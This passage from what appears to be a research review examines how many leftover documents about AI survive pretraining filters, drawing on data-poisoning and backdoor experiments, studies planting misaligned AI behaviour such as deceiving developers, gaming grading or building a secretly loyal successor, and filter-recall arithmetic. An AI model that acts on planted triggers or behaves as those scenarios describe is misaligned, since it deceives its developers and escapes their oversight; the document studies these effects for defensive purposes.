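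The researchers attribute this to contrast between the planted and clean examples. In the planted examples, Michael's name and the number task always occur together, so the trait could go with either. The clean examples show the same task without the name or the trait, which leaves the name as the difference. Two further tests fit this explanation. The German disappeared when the researchers removed the names from all examples, and it never emerged when they replaced the clean number lists with general instructions.

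A small regression model makes the idea more precise. With *p* planted and *m* clean examples, the share of the trait that the model shows after the trigger is

*L* = 1 / (1 + *B* / *p* + *B* / (*A* + *q* × *m*))

Here *q* measures how closely the clean task resembles the planted one, from 0 to 1, while *A* and *B* represent how strongly fine-tuning tends to keep the model close to its original state. The researchers set *A* to 50 and *B* to 1,500 for illustration. With these values, 5,000 planted examples alone give 3%, and adding 100,000 closely matched clean ones gives 76%. If the clean examples are unrelated, the result stays at 3%. The 76% is close to the measured 72%, but this proves little because the constants are only illustrative.

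Similar effects appeared without subliminal learning. In one experiment, the planted answers were bird names from an 1838 book that have since gone out of use. After fine-tuning on 600 of these, Qwen3-8B responded like someone from the 19th century to about 8% of prompts with the trigger. Adding 20,000 current bird names raised this to 72%. In another experiment, the planted examples showed a model gaming the grading of its tasks when the prompt asked it to. Mixing in ordinary answers under an ordinary prompt raised the rate of broadly misaligned responses under the prompt that asked for gaming from 6.7% to 15.7%.

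The number of planted examples still matters. With 100,000 clean number lists and batches of 128 examples, 400 planted lists had no effect, 500 produced German in 18% of triggered answers by the end of training, and 1,500 produced it in 70%. The minimum effective count in this setup is therefore about 500, but it depends on the batch size. With 500 planted lists, nine runs with batches of 16, 32 or 64 produced no German. One of three runs with batches of 128 produced it, as did all three runs with batches of 256, though one of these only barely.

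When the number of planted examples was near the minimum needed, too much clean text also suppressed the effect. With 500 planted lists and batches of 128, the rate peaked at 10% to 24% in runs with 25,000 clean lists, but at no more than 2% with 200,000. The peak began to fall when batches averaged fewer than one planted example. But with 1,500 planted lists, the effect persisted even with 400,000 clean ones, when only about one planted example appeared in every two batches. So a share that was harmless with few planted examples could be effective with more.

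In *Homeopathic Learning*, spreading planted text too thinly across batches made it useless, whereas Souly and colleagues found that crowding it into a batch wasted some of it. Pretraining on a restricted corpus would spread residual documents thinly, since at a residual fraction of 0.01% most batches contain none. But this can't be relied on for protection, because 250 scattered documents were enough to teach models to produce gibberish in pretraining. Apart from a simple image classifier, the experiments in *Homeopathic Learning* involved only fine-tuning small language models.

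These studies show that residual documents which look harmless by themselves may not be harmless in the full corpus. A restricted corpus contains many human questions and answers that resemble a chatbot's self-description, except that they don't mention AI. Such text could supply the contrast that ties a habit to being an AI, though none of these studies tested this.

### A simple model of competition

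What else the corpus teaches about the same situation may explain part of the disagreement between these studies. Competing documents are documents that teach a different response to the same context as the residual documents. Suppose the context is a user asking the model what it is. Let *k* be the number of residual documents that teach one answer and *c* the number of competing documents that teach others. As an illustration only, assume that the model gives the first answer with probability

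*k* / (*k* + *c*)

If *k* = 100,000 and *c* = 400,000, the probability is 20%. If the corpus then grows from one billion documents to ten billion and the developer still limits *k* to 0.01% of the total, *k* can rise to one million.

The result depends on what happens to *c*. If *c* stays at 400,000, for example because the developer wrote a fixed set of competing documents, the probability rises to 1,000,000 / 1,400,000, or 71%, and the percentage limit fails. If the competing documents come from the web like everything else, *c* rises to 4,000,000, the probability stays at 20%, and the percentage limit works. Limiting *k* to 100,000 would keep the probability at 20% in the first case and reduce it to 2.4% in the second.

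| Competing documents | 1 billion documents, *k* = 100,000 | 10 billion documents, *k* = 1,000,000 | 10 billion documents, *k* = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 400,000 | 20% | 71% | 20% |
| Growing with the corpus | 20% | 20% | 2.4% |

If *c* is a constant share of the corpus, the corpus size cancels out of the formula and only the fractions matter, but if *c* is a fixed number, the count decides the result. The formula is too simple for an odd trigger phrase, where *c* is practically zero. It then gives 100% for any *k*, although 100 documents failed in the experiments of Souly and colleagues. The formula therefore needs a second condition, that *k* must reach the minimum effective count before the residual documents have any effect.

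The planted preferences allow a rough check of the idea. Suppose planted text can shift a preference by at most 20 points, and measure *k* and *c* in tokens. With *c* at 400,000 tokens, the formula predicts shifts of 11.3, 18.6 and 19.8 points for the largest model before fine-tuning, and the measured shifts were 11.2, 18.7 and 19.0. For the smallest model, a *c* of about 200,000 tokens fits fairly well. So *c* seems to have doubled while the corpus grew twentyfold. If *c* had also grown twentyfold, the largest model's preference should have shifted by only about 2 points at the lowest rate.

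That is surprising, because web text about Boeing and Airbus must have grown with the corpus. Perhaps very little of it compares the two companies in a way that competes with the planted answers, or perhaps competition grew and the larger model made up for it by learning more from each example. The data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, and a curve with two adjustable parameters fits three points fairly easily. But more text on the same subject doesn't necessarily mean more competing text.

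*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* also finds, in a simplified regression problem, that planted data does most harm where clean data on the same point is scarce. Each training sample in this problem affects one of many separate parameters. If each parameter gets only a few clean samples, one planted sample can distort it badly, and the damage grows in proportion to the planted share. If each gets many, the clean samples dilute the planted ones, and the damage grows only with the square of the share. These rates apply to planted errors of a fixed size, while the paper's full result also allows for a cap on extreme samples.

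### What a filter does to the ratio

A filter that can't tell residual documents from competing ones removes both at the same rate, so the fraction stays the same. Suppose an unfiltered corpus contains 10 million documents that teach an unwanted answer and 40 million that teach other answers in the same context. The formula gives 20%. A filter with 99% recall for both kinds leaves 100,000 and 400,000, which is still 20%. Raising the recall to 99.99% leaves 1,000 and 4,000, which is also 20%.

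The filter helps only once *k* falls below the minimum effective count. If that count were 250, a round number taken from the gibberish experiments, the developer would need a recall of at least 99.9975%. The biology blocklist of O'Brien and colleagues achieved about 98%, which would leave 200,000 unwanted documents here.

A filter that catches more of the competing documents than the unwanted ones raises the probability. If it removes 99% of the unwanted documents and 99.9% of the competing ones, 100,000 unwanted and 40,000 competing documents are left, and the probability rises from 20% to 71%. This could happen if, say, sober explanations of AI nearly always contain a term on the blocklist while fiction about thinking machines often contains none. A narrow filter that removes 99% of the unwanted documents and none of the competing ones would lower the probability to 0.25%.

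On this view, a filter's precision matters beyond saving useful text, because the harmless documents that a broad blocklist removes may be the ones suppressing the unwanted response. This view would also explain why Tice and colleagues found that adding text about well-behaved AI systems, which raises *c*, generally worked better than filtering. But they did not set out to test this formula, and other explanations are possible.

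The formula treats every document as equally influential, wherever it occurs in training. If a model forgets residual and competing documents at the same speed, their ratio stays the same, but fewer residual documents still matter, and their number may fall below the minimum. The formula also leaves out how documents are distributed across batches, the model's capacity, and the effect of contrast. In *Homeopathic Learning*, clean number lists raised the rate of German answers from zero to 72%. The formula predicts no effect, because none of the lists mentioned Michael and so they were not competing documents.

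The hardest practical problem is deciding what belongs in *c*. If the context is any question about who the speaker is, the competing documents include the many pages in which people describe themselves. The number of these pages grows with the corpus and an AI filter doesn't remove them, so a percentage limit looks reasonable. If the context is a sentence that begins "as an AI language model", nearly all the competing documents are about AI and the filter removes them too, which suggests limiting the number of documents instead.

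## What is known about documents that describe AI systems

Documents that describe AI systems have no rare trigger and usually compete with other text about AI, so the poisoning experiments can't show whether their effect on a model depends on their number or their share of the corpus. The closest evidence comes from two projects that pretrained models with different amounts of text about AI, and from a count of chatbot phrases in published training data.

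### Removing text about AI and adding more

To test self-fulfilling misalignment, Tice and colleagues pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, including midtraining, and changed only the text about AI.

One model trained on unfiltered web text. A second trained on text filtered with the blocklist, which removed 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the midtraining data. Two more trained on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, which other language models had written in the style of news articles, research papers or science fiction. The negative documents showed an AI system taking a misaligned action, such as deceiving its developers. The positive ones showed it taking the aligned action and explained why it avoided the misaligned one. Each set had roughly 7.5 million documents, or 5.5 billion tokens, and made up about 1% of the training data.

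The test had 4,174 questions, each presenting a scenario with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make it either faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the current model's values. Articles, blog posts and podcasts supplied the material for 2,671 questions. The synthetic documents covered the same scenarios as these questions, with an average of almost 2,800 negative and just over 2,800 positive documents per question. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching synthetic documents, so they test whether an effect extends beyond the scenarios in the training data.

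The table gives the share of questions on which each model chose the misaligned action. A base model has not yet gone through post-training. For the post-trained models, the instruction "You are an AI assistant" came before each question.

| Training data | Synthetic tokens | Base model, article questions | Base model, held-out questions | Post-trained, article questions | Post-trained, held-out questions |
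|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | none | 45% | 40% | 41% | 39% |
| Filtered | none | 31% | 22% | 31% | 26% |
| Negative text throughout | 5.5 billion | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Negative text in midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 67% | 60% | 47% | 41% |
| Negative text after midtraining | 0.5 billion | 74% | 68% | 48% | 43% |
| Positive text throughout | 5.5 billion | 9% | 6% | 12% | 10% |
| Positive text in midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6% | 4% | 20% | 20% |
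| Positive text after midtraining | 0.5 billion | 1% | 1% | 14% | 14% |

Filtering reduced misaligned choices by 14 percentage points on the article questions and 18 on the held-out ones. Positive text throughout training reduced them by 36 and 34 points, respectively. Negative text throughout training increased them by only 6 points on the article questions and did not increase them on the held-out ones, even though the model had trained on millions of documents about AI systems behaving badly.

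### A tenth of the text, added late

The rows on late insertion are this study's closest thing to a test of dose. For these models, Tice and colleagues mixed only half a billion synthetic tokens, about 680,000 documents of average length, either into midtraining or into one billion further tokens of training at the end. Before post-training, this smaller amount changed the models' choices more than the full amount did.

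One model trained on negative text throughout, and another only in midtraining. Both had the same midtraining mix, but the first had already trained on ten times as much negative text. If the synthetic documents are treated as leftovers from filtering, its residual count and residual fraction were both about eleven times as high. Yet it chose the misaligned action 51% of the time, compared with 67% for the other model, which neither the count rule nor the fraction rule predicts. Forgetting can't explain the difference, because both models had equally recent negative text. Something about the early exposure seems to have weakened the effect of the later documents. Tice and colleagues found no obvious error in their setup that would account for this, and they say the field's understanding of these dynamics is still at an early stage.

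The density of the synthetic text mattered less than one might expect. The same amount of it made up 1% of midtraining in one case and half of the extra billion tokens at the end in the other. At fifty times the density, the figure was 74% instead of 67% for negative text and 1% instead of 6% for positive text. This fits a rule based on the number of documents better than one based on their frequency. However, the denser text also came last, which alone could have caused the difference.

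Far fewer than 680,000 documents of this kind might have been enough. The models usually reached their final rate of misaligned choices fairly early in midtraining. Tice and colleagues tested them every 8.4 billion tokens, so by the first test a model had trained on only about 84 million synthetic tokens from midtraining, or more than 110,000 documents. The study doesn't show whether the minimum is near the 250 documents of the gibberish experiments, because Tice and colleagues tried no amount that small.

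We can also predict little from the quantity of text without knowing its content. A side experiment mixed 5,219 old stories, rewritten to include a kind and steadfast AI companion, into the midtraining data. The stories totaled 881 million tokens, compared with half a billion for the scenario documents, but reduced misaligned choices far less. Perhaps the stories spent most of their tokens on plot and scenery, or perhaps the scenario documents worked better because they resembled the test. The stories were also far longer, so there were about 130 scenario documents for every story. In this comparison, a limit stated in tokens would rank the stories as more influential, although they had less effect.

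### What remains after post-training

All the models went through the same post-training, which included about 150,000 safety examples. Filtering still helped afterward, but less than before. With the prompt "You are an AI assistant", the gap between the unfiltered and filtered models was 10 points on the article questions. It was 6 points when the prompt also asked for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, and 4 points with no such prompt. Developers who each tested only one of these conditions could get quite different estimates of the filter's effect.

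Negative text added late in training left the post-trained model worse than the unfiltered one, at 47% or 48% compared with 41%, but the same kind of text spread over the whole of training left it considerably better, at 27%. Tice and colleagues suggest, following other research on toxic text, that a bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has learned to represent it clearly. If this is right, the number of negative documents doesn't determine whether they make the finished assistant better or worse.

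This result complicates the argument for restricting a corpus, since the ordinary documents left after filtering are spread over training, like the negative text that helped. But it comes from a single model with no repeat run, and that model's midtraining had already produced an unexplained drop in misalignment. Leaving such text in because of this result would be unwise.

The positive text lost some of its effect in post-training, especially for the model that had encountered it only in midtraining, whose rate rose from 6% to 20%. The model that had positive text from the start ended at 12%, so the full amount had an advantage after post-training, though adding the text at the very end worked nearly as well, at 14%. The differences between models also survived further fine-tuning on 728 million tokens of code and multiple-choice questions. But after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky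 financial advice or dangerous sports tips, all four of the main models became broadly misaligned, whatever they had trained on before.

### What the blocklist kept

Tice and colleagues say that the filter preserved the model's basic knowledge of AI, which it wasn't designed to remove. The word "AI" flagged a document only when it appeared with one of 336 words that have a negative or threatening sense. A newspaper article praising a hospital's new AI scheduler could stay in the corpus if it used none of those words, and so could a chatbot's reply that began "As an AI, I'd be happy to help".

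The filtered corpus therefore had less AI discourse than the unfiltered one, and what remained probably portrayed AI more positively. Either change could have lowered the rate of misaligned choices. In the *k* / (*k* + *c*) model, such a filter removes unwanted documents while keeping many of the competing ones, which is the case where filtering works best. The drop from 45% to 31% therefore doesn't show what a filter would achieve if it removed all mentions of AI, both positive and negative.

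Nobody knows how many documents about AI remained after filtering. The blocklist scored perfectly on the 230 labelled examples, but it was designed to do so, so the score isn't an independent measurement. Tice and colleagues also replaced the removed text by resampling what remained. This increased the training data from 453.5 billion distinct tokens to 500 billion in total, so each remaining document, including any about AI that the filter missed, appeared about 1.1 times on average. The study doesn't establish how many remaining documents about AI correspond to the filtered model's 31%.

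### What a forced choice can't show

Every question in the test offers two actions, and the researchers record which one the model assigns a higher probability. A model that has not learned what an AI assistant is will still favour one of them. It might favour what a decent person in a story would do, and so look well aligned. A low misalignment score could therefore mean that the model learned a benign self-description from the corpus, or that it learned no self-description at all. The difference may matter a great deal to a developer who restricts a corpus.

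On multiple-choice personality questions that addressed the model as an AI, the filtered base model's answers were nearer to chance than the unfiltered model's, and it scored higher on traits such as psychopathy. Tice and colleagues think the filtered model probably had little understanding of how an AI system should behave. If so, the filter worked, even though the result looked bad on one test and good on another.

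A preference for one answer position could also affect the main result. The researchers asked each question with the two actions in both orders and averaged the answers, so a model that always chose the first option would score exactly 50%. The unfiltered base model favored one position more strongly than any other model did. Some of its 45% may come from this preference, in which case filtering changed how the model portrays AI systems by less than 14 points.

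The questions do measure something, since the intended choice is obvious to a capable model. GPT-5.2, a much stronger model from OpenAI, chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time as a helpful assistant and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI. But this doesn't show that a 6.9-billion-parameter model's choices reveal what it takes itself to be.

### The case for adding positive text

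Tice and colleagues conclude that developers may do better to add good examples than to try to find every bad one. Results on their own test support this. Combining the filter with positive text throughout training lowered the base model's rate to 4%, compared with 9% for positive text alone, but after post-training the two were within about 2 points of each other. A billion synthetic tokens cost them only about $500, and a developer can add the documents to an existing base model without starting again. Adding the text lowered average scores across seven general ability benchmarks by 2 to 4 points.

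The proposed explanation is that the positive documents often describe an AI that considers the misaligned action and rejects it. The model trained on filtered data has hardly encountered such situations, so it has no example to follow when one comes up.

The same explanation shows why the method doesn't suit every developer who restricts a corpus. Training on documents of this kind teaches the model that it is an AI, that people worry about AI deception, and what deception would look like. A developer who wants a well-behaved assistant may want this. A developer who wants a model with little information about AI systems, or a comparison model for research, can't use these documents without defeating the purpose of the filter. For those developers, the number of documents left after filtering still matters, and the evidence on positive text doesn't resolve that problem.

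### Counting "as an AI language model"

Most of the synthetic documents described AI systems from outside. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) covers the narrower category of self-description, with counts of exact phrases in four published datasets. The Pile is a pretraining corpus from before chatbot transcripts were common on the web, and Dolma v1.7 is a later one that includes them. The other two are post-training datasets for OLMo 2, an open model. One contains example conversations for fine-tuning, and the other contains pairs of better and worse answers.

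In the paper's main table, "as an AI language model" occurs 0 times per billion tokens in the Pile, 0.28 in Dolma, 2,664 in the conversations and 4,907 in the answer pairs. The next table gives the number of occurrences instead, combining versions with and without an initial capital.

| Phrase | Pile (383 billion tokens) | Dolma v1.7 (2.6 trillion tokens) | Conversations (0.65 billion tokens) | Answer pairs (0.53 billion tokens) |
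|---|---|---|---|---|
| "as an AI language model" | 0 | 742 | 1,737 | 2,591 |
| "as an AI, I" | 8 | 229 | 4,458 | 1,452 |
| "I am an AI" | 95 | 1,795 | 331 | 400 |
| "I am a language model" | 0 | 86 | 27 | 77 |

The first phrase occurs more than 9,000 times as often per token in the conversations as in Dolma. Its total count is only 2.3 times as high, because Dolma is about 4,000 times as large, and "I am an AI" occurs more times in Dolma than in the conversations. Whether the amount of self-description in pretraining data is negligible therefore depends on whether the measure is a rate or a count. The phrase's rate of 0.28 per billion tokens seems negligible, but its 742 occurrences could be spread across as many as 742 documents, about three times as many as the gibberish attack needed.

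These are counts of exact strings, and one page can contain several. The search misses paraphrases. The figures for the answer pairs include the rejected answers, so some of those phrases are examples of what the model should avoid. Dolma v1.7 is only a stand-in for OLMo 2's actual training corpus. A current web corpus probably contains much more self-description, given how much text chatbots have since added to the web.

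Šekrst then looked for the effect of these phrases in the models. One test gave each model the words "As an AI language model, I don't have" and compared the probabilities of six possible next words. After four trillion tokens of pretraining, the OLMo 2 base model with about one billion parameters gave "access" 96% and "feelings" 0.1%. The figure for "feelings" had stayed below 2% since the first few checkpoints. A single stage of fine-tuning on the example conversations raised it to 25%.

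At Dolma's rate, the base model's pretraining data would have contained the opening phrase about 1,100 times. The 1,737 occurrences in the conversations had a far greater effect, which is hard to explain if only the count matters. But the conversations came last in training, were concentrated, and put the phrase in the assistant's own turns. The experiment doesn't show which of these differences mattered. It does show that several hundred scattered occurrences of a phrase about AI aren't always enough to make a model use it habitually.

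During pretraining, the OLMo model learned to write lines for a chatbot. When a prompt began a story in which someone questions a chatbot, the base model sometimes continued with first-person statements about being an AI. These story prompts accounted for 74% of all such statements. A plain question produced them only 0.8% of the time. Models trained on the Pile almost never made such statements. Of 42,500 continuations by Pythia-410M, a model with 410 million parameters, 62 contained words that looked like an AI describing itself, and inspection showed that all 62 were accidental.

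OLMo's chatbot lines were absent after one billion tokens of training and present at the next checkpoint, at 147 billion. After that they fluctuated without growing further. At Dolma's rate, the four phrases in the table would have occurred about 160 times by that checkpoint and about 4,400 times by the end of training. The count grew 27-fold, while the share and the behaviour stayed roughly constant. This is what the fraction rule predicts, but it also fits a count rule in which a small number of documents is enough and more add nothing. A single run can't separate the two.

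Post-training made the model speak as an AI mainly when the prompt looked like a chat. The finished OLMo assistant made first-person statements about being an AI in 34% of its continuations when the prompt had the usual chat markers, and in 5% when it did not. When asked to write a diary entry as itself, the assistant described a human day in 24 of 25 attempts, with details such as a walk by a river or a jog through the park. Open questions like this can reveal a missing or unstable self-description that a choice between two actions would not show.

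### Giving the model a voice from the start

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, deliberately added self-description to pretraining data. They had a language model write short first-person comments on ordinary web documents, guided by a written list of values that they call a constitution. Each comment followed a special marker that later also introduced the assistant's answers in chat. Their main models had 3 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens. About 51 million documents, or 10% of the total, contained a comment, but the comments averaged only 53 tokens each and made up 0.55% of all tokens. The percentage therefore depends on whether one counts documents or tokens.

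The researchers mostly varied the timing of the comments, not the amount. One model trained on them throughout pretraining, another only near the end, and a third at both times, so it saw each comment twice. After the same post-training, the model that saw comments from the start chose a risky action in moral dilemmas 19 percentage points less often than the one that saw them late. Seeing each comment twice brought no comparable further gain in values, which suggests that the amount was already past the point where more text helps. Late comments worked at least as well as early ones for resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

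This seems to contradict the strong effect of late text in Tice and colleagues' experiments. Comparing models at the same stage resolves part of the conflict. Late text had its strongest effect in base models, whereas Minder and colleagues tested their models after post-training. By that stage in Tice and colleagues' experiments, positive text confined to midtraining had also fallen behind positive text included from the start, at 20% compared with 12%. Text added at the very end did not fall far behind, so the two studies still don't agree completely.

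Two smaller models, each with 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens, offer some indirect evidence about dose. Including comments from the start of training reduced risky choices by only about 2 points relative to the model without comments, compared with 18 points at the larger scale. If a tenth of documents carried comments in both cases, the share stayed constant while the number of commented documents grew fivefold and the effect grew ninefold, which favours the count rule. However, the larger model was also more capable, and a weak model may handle moral dilemmas too poorly for its values to show.

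The experiments with the smaller model also separate self-description from other AI discourse better than any other work so far. When the comments were in the third person, the model followed the constitution hardly better than a model without any comments. The number of annotated documents was the same, so the grammatical person evidently mattered. This doesn't show that third-person text is harmless, because Tice and colleagues changed their models' choices with documents that mostly describe AI systems from outside. But a limit that counts a news story about AI and a chatbot's statement about itself as one document each may be adding up documents with very different effects.

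How much of the pretrained voice came through depended on post-training. The advantage in moral dilemmas appeared only when the post-training conversations had the same style as the comments. In another test, the researchers removed every post-training conversation that cited a particular article of the constitution. The model without comments never cited the missing articles, while the model trained with comments from the start still cited them at 21% of its usual rate on average. That model kept citing four of the five articles tested, but not the fifth, which the pretraining comments had cited only very rarely. This is only one case, but there may be a threshold for how often a statement must occur in pretraining to reappear in the finished assistant without help from post-training.

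### The missing dose-response curve

A dose-response curve would show how the strength of a behaviour changes with the number of documents that teach it. No such curve for self-description has turned up in the published research. Tice and colleagues used three amounts of synthetic text, including none, but changed the timing along with the amount. They also used only one corpus size, so even more doses couldn't have shown whether the effect depends on the number of documents or on their share of the corpus. They leave open whether a fixed quantity is enough. Cost is one obstacle to finding out. They estimate that training one model costs about $35,000, so even five doses at a single corpus size would cost about $175,000.

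*Social Priors* (2026) comes closest to providing a dose-response curve, though it concerns descriptions of AI users, not of the model itself. It plots what models believe after different doses of documents, with three training runs per dose. The paper warns that its horizontal axis counts repeated presentations of the same documents. It also doesn't control for how varied the documents were or how much ordinary text came with them, and setting a limit for a large corpus would require that information.

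In *Believe It or Not* (2025), researchers fine-tuned models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 or 40,000 synthetic documents, each about 500 tokens long, that treated an invented claim as true. The models typically began to accept the claim between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, which is 8 to 40 times the number in the gibberish attack. Belief continued to strengthen with more documents, with no sharp point at which the effect was complete.

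Stranger claims needed more distinct documents. With the length of training held constant, the researchers could substantially cut the number of distinct documents for plausible claims without losing the effect, but not for egregious ones. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that mixing ordinary pretraining text into the planted documents and using fewer documents each affected how much models believed the claims. This is some evidence that the number of documents alone doesn't determine belief, though again only in fine-tuning.

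A statement about what the model is could resemble a plausible claim more than an egregious one, because a model trained on a restricted corpus has learned few facts about AI systems that would contradict it. A prompt that calls the model an AI assistant also makes the statement immediately relevant. The model might therefore learn a self-description from fewer documents than these figures suggest, and it might need even fewer if the filter removes more of the other text about AI.

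## What filters leave behind as a corpus grows

A developer can calculate how many documents a filter lets through, even without a dose-response curve for self-description. That number grows in proportion to the corpus.

### From recall to residual count

Let *p* be the share of target documents in the corpus before filtering and *r* the filter's recall. The filter misses a share 1 − *r* of the targets, so the residual count is

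*K* = (1 − *r*) × *p* × *N*

In the example corpus, *N* is one billion and *p* is 1%. A filter with 99% recall leaves 0.01 × 0.01 × 1,000,000,000 = 100,000 documents. In a corpus of ten billion, the same filter leaves a million. (The developer replaces what the filter removes, and the replacements bring in about 1% more residual documents, which the formula ignores.)

The residual fraction, (1 − *r*) × *p*, depends on the share of target documents but not on the corpus size. If AI's share of web text doubles, the fraction and the count both double.

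To leave at most *B* documents, the developer needs a recall of

*r* ≥ 1 − *B* / (*p* × *N*)

For *B* = 100, the filter must catch 99.999% of the targets in the smaller corpus, missing at most one in 100,000. In the larger corpus, it must catch 99.9999%, missing at most one in a million.

| Recall | Targets missed | Left in 1 billion documents | Left in 10 billion documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 1 in 50 | 200,000 | 2,000,000 |
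| 99% | 1 in 100 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 99.99% | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 99.999% | 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 99.9999% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | 100 |

The value of *B* used here, 100, is only the largest number of planted documents that failed to produce gibberish in Souly and colleagues' experiments. It is not a known safe level for self-description or anything else, and a different *B* would change the required recall.

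The formula also treats recall as constant as the corpus grows, which may be optimistic. A developer who needs ten times as much text will probably have to accept sources that the filter wasn't designed for, such as forum posts, transcripts or pages in other languages. If recall falls from 99% to 98% while the corpus grows tenfold, the number of residual documents grows twentyfold.

### How accurate existing filters are

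O'Brien and colleagues' biology blocklist had a recall of about 98% on two test sets, so it missed about one target in 50. That is about 2,000 times the miss rate allowed for the smaller example corpus when *B* = 100.

Even with the 98% figure, we don't know how many ordinary web pages on the target subjects the blocklist misses. The first test set consists of scientific papers and versions that a language model rewrote as lectures, exams or articles. The second adds web pages, but O'Brien and colleagues took these from documents that the blocklist had already flagged, so it could hardly miss any of them. The published figures are consistent with this, as they imply about 194 misses in each set, although the second contains about 1,000 more target documents.

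The second stage of the pipeline, a classifier, can clear documents that the first stage flagged but can't add any that it missed. This improves precision but lowers recall. O'Brien and colleagues limited the loss of recall by setting a very low threshold. The classifier scores each part of a document between 0 and 1, and they removed the whole document if any part scored above 0.0105.

Still, the filters worked. A version of the pipeline with a threshold of 0.5 removed 0.94% of the pretraining documents, or about 3.9 million. If that is roughly the number of targets, a miss rate of 2% would leave about 80,000 of them in the corpus. Yet when the filtered models rated each possible answer to a biology question separately, they chose the right one 24% to 27% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing and 36% for the unfiltered model. The classifier's extra misses also did little harm. Models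 trained with both filtering stages throughout averaged 30.5% on the two main tests of this knowledge, compared with 29.9% for models trained with the blocklist alone.

Tens of thousands of missed documents may therefore be harmless when each one contains different facts, which agrees with what Gu and colleagues found about facts too rare to learn. Self-description is more repetitive, and a model can learn the same habit from thousands of pages, so a filter good enough for specialist biology may not be good enough for self-description.

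### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Recall also depends on what counts as a target document. In the educational web pages that Rathi and Radford filtered, their token classifier found at least one medical token in about 77% of documents, but their document classifier labelled only 18% as medical. A filter could remove all the documents labelled medical and still leave medical text in most of the corpus.

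Filtering single tokens requires labels for single tokens, which are rare. Rathi and Radford produced them with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a language model's internal activity into features, many of which have a recognisable meaning. They marked a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features, then extended the mark to neighbouring tokens with weaker activation. This let them mark a whole phrase such as "insert the catheter" instead of just its last word. Labelling an entire corpus this way would have taken too much compute, so they used the labels to train a much smaller classifier.

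In one study, researchers either skipped the flagged tokens when calculating the model's errors during pretraining or replaced them with a placeholder. The model still reads a skipped token as context but isn't trained to predict it. Replacement worked better. The study's largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

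The classifier behind these results disagreed with the labels on 11% of tokens. To see how much such errors matter, Rathi and Radford flipped some of its decisions at random and trained models of up to 521 million parameters on the result. A small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective when the rate was low, but mattered less when it was already high. Modest improvements to a mediocre filter may therefore bring little benefit until it becomes quite accurate.

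Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, although the largest model trained on about 30 times as much text as the smallest, and so presumably on about 30 times as many missed tokens. This seems to contradict the count rule, but they measured effectiveness by comparing each filtered model with unfiltered ones, which also learn more medicine as they grow. The filtered models still improved at medical text, but more slowly. They also caution that the trend could reverse if much larger models can learn a dangerous ability from the few samples the filter misses.

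### What higher recall costs

A developer can raise a classifier's recall by lowering its threshold, but this also removes more harmless documents. The total number removed is

*r* × *p* × *N* / precision

With 99% recall and 50% precision, a filter removes 19.8 million documents from the example corpus, half of them harmless. If raising recall to 99.999% lowers precision to 10%, the filter removes 100 million documents, a tenth of the corpus, and 90 million of them are harmless. In the extreme case, a filter that removes everything has perfect recall and 1% precision.

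A filter's precision on a test set can overstate its precision on web data, where targets are much rarer. O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist had 44% precision on a test set in which more than a third of the documents were targets. The classifier scored only about a ninth of the pretraining documents flagged by the blocklist above 0.5. If the classifier was roughly right, nearly nine out of ten documents that the blocklist removed were harmless.

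Even with the classifier added at its low threshold, some removals were odd. The removed documents included an encyclopedia article about a college basketball tournament that the pandemic had cut short, a news report on oil prices and a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering.

Losing this much text did little damage to general ability. The model trained with the blocklist alone averaged 55.5% on four general benchmarks, compared with 56.1% for the unfiltered model. The harm is mainly to neighbouring subjects. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, removed the documents with the strongest medical focus from an educational corpus, up to 20% of its tokens. Their largest model, with about one billion parameters, became slightly better at predicting general text. But its prediction error, measured as loss, rose about a third as much on biology questions as on medical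 ones. A strict filter for text about AI would probably do similar damage to a model's knowledge of machine learning and perhaps of computing in general.

More training can make up for some of this. Rathi and Radford lowered their classifier's threshold until it removed a large share of all tokens. Every model became worse at ordinary text, but with enough scale, these aggressive filters came closer to the ideal of removing only medicine. They argue that a filter with low precision still removes a larger proportion of the medical text than of everything else, and a large enough model can learn the non-medical material from what remains. This is less useful to a developer who is already running out of text.

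Filtering only the later part of training would remove less text, but it works badly. In experiments, starting the filter 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective.

### Which documents get through

A filter repeatedly misses the same kinds of documents, usually those least like the examples its designers worked from, so the text left behind is not a random sample of what the filter was meant to remove.

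Paraphrase is the obvious problem for a blocklist, but it matters less in specialist biology, because a paper about phleboviruses can hardly avoid naming them. Most of the rewritten papers in O'Brien and colleagues' test sets evidently kept enough technical terms for the blocklist to flag them. An AI can describe itself without technical terms, though, in a sentence such as "I was built to answer questions, and I never get tired", which a list of AI terms wouldn't match.

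Fiction can avoid the vocabulary too. A novel may refer to its thinking machine as "the ship" or "the voice", or by a first name, and never mention a computer. Even Tice and colleagues' blocklist, which was broad enough to flag 9.30% of their pretraining data, depended on particular words.

Filters can also miss text in other languages. O'Brien and colleagues trained their classifier only on English, and they suspect this caused errors on translation exercises. Models can learn even from foreign text that doesn't fill a whole document. Rathi and Radford point to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, which picked up some basic French from short snippets in English documents.

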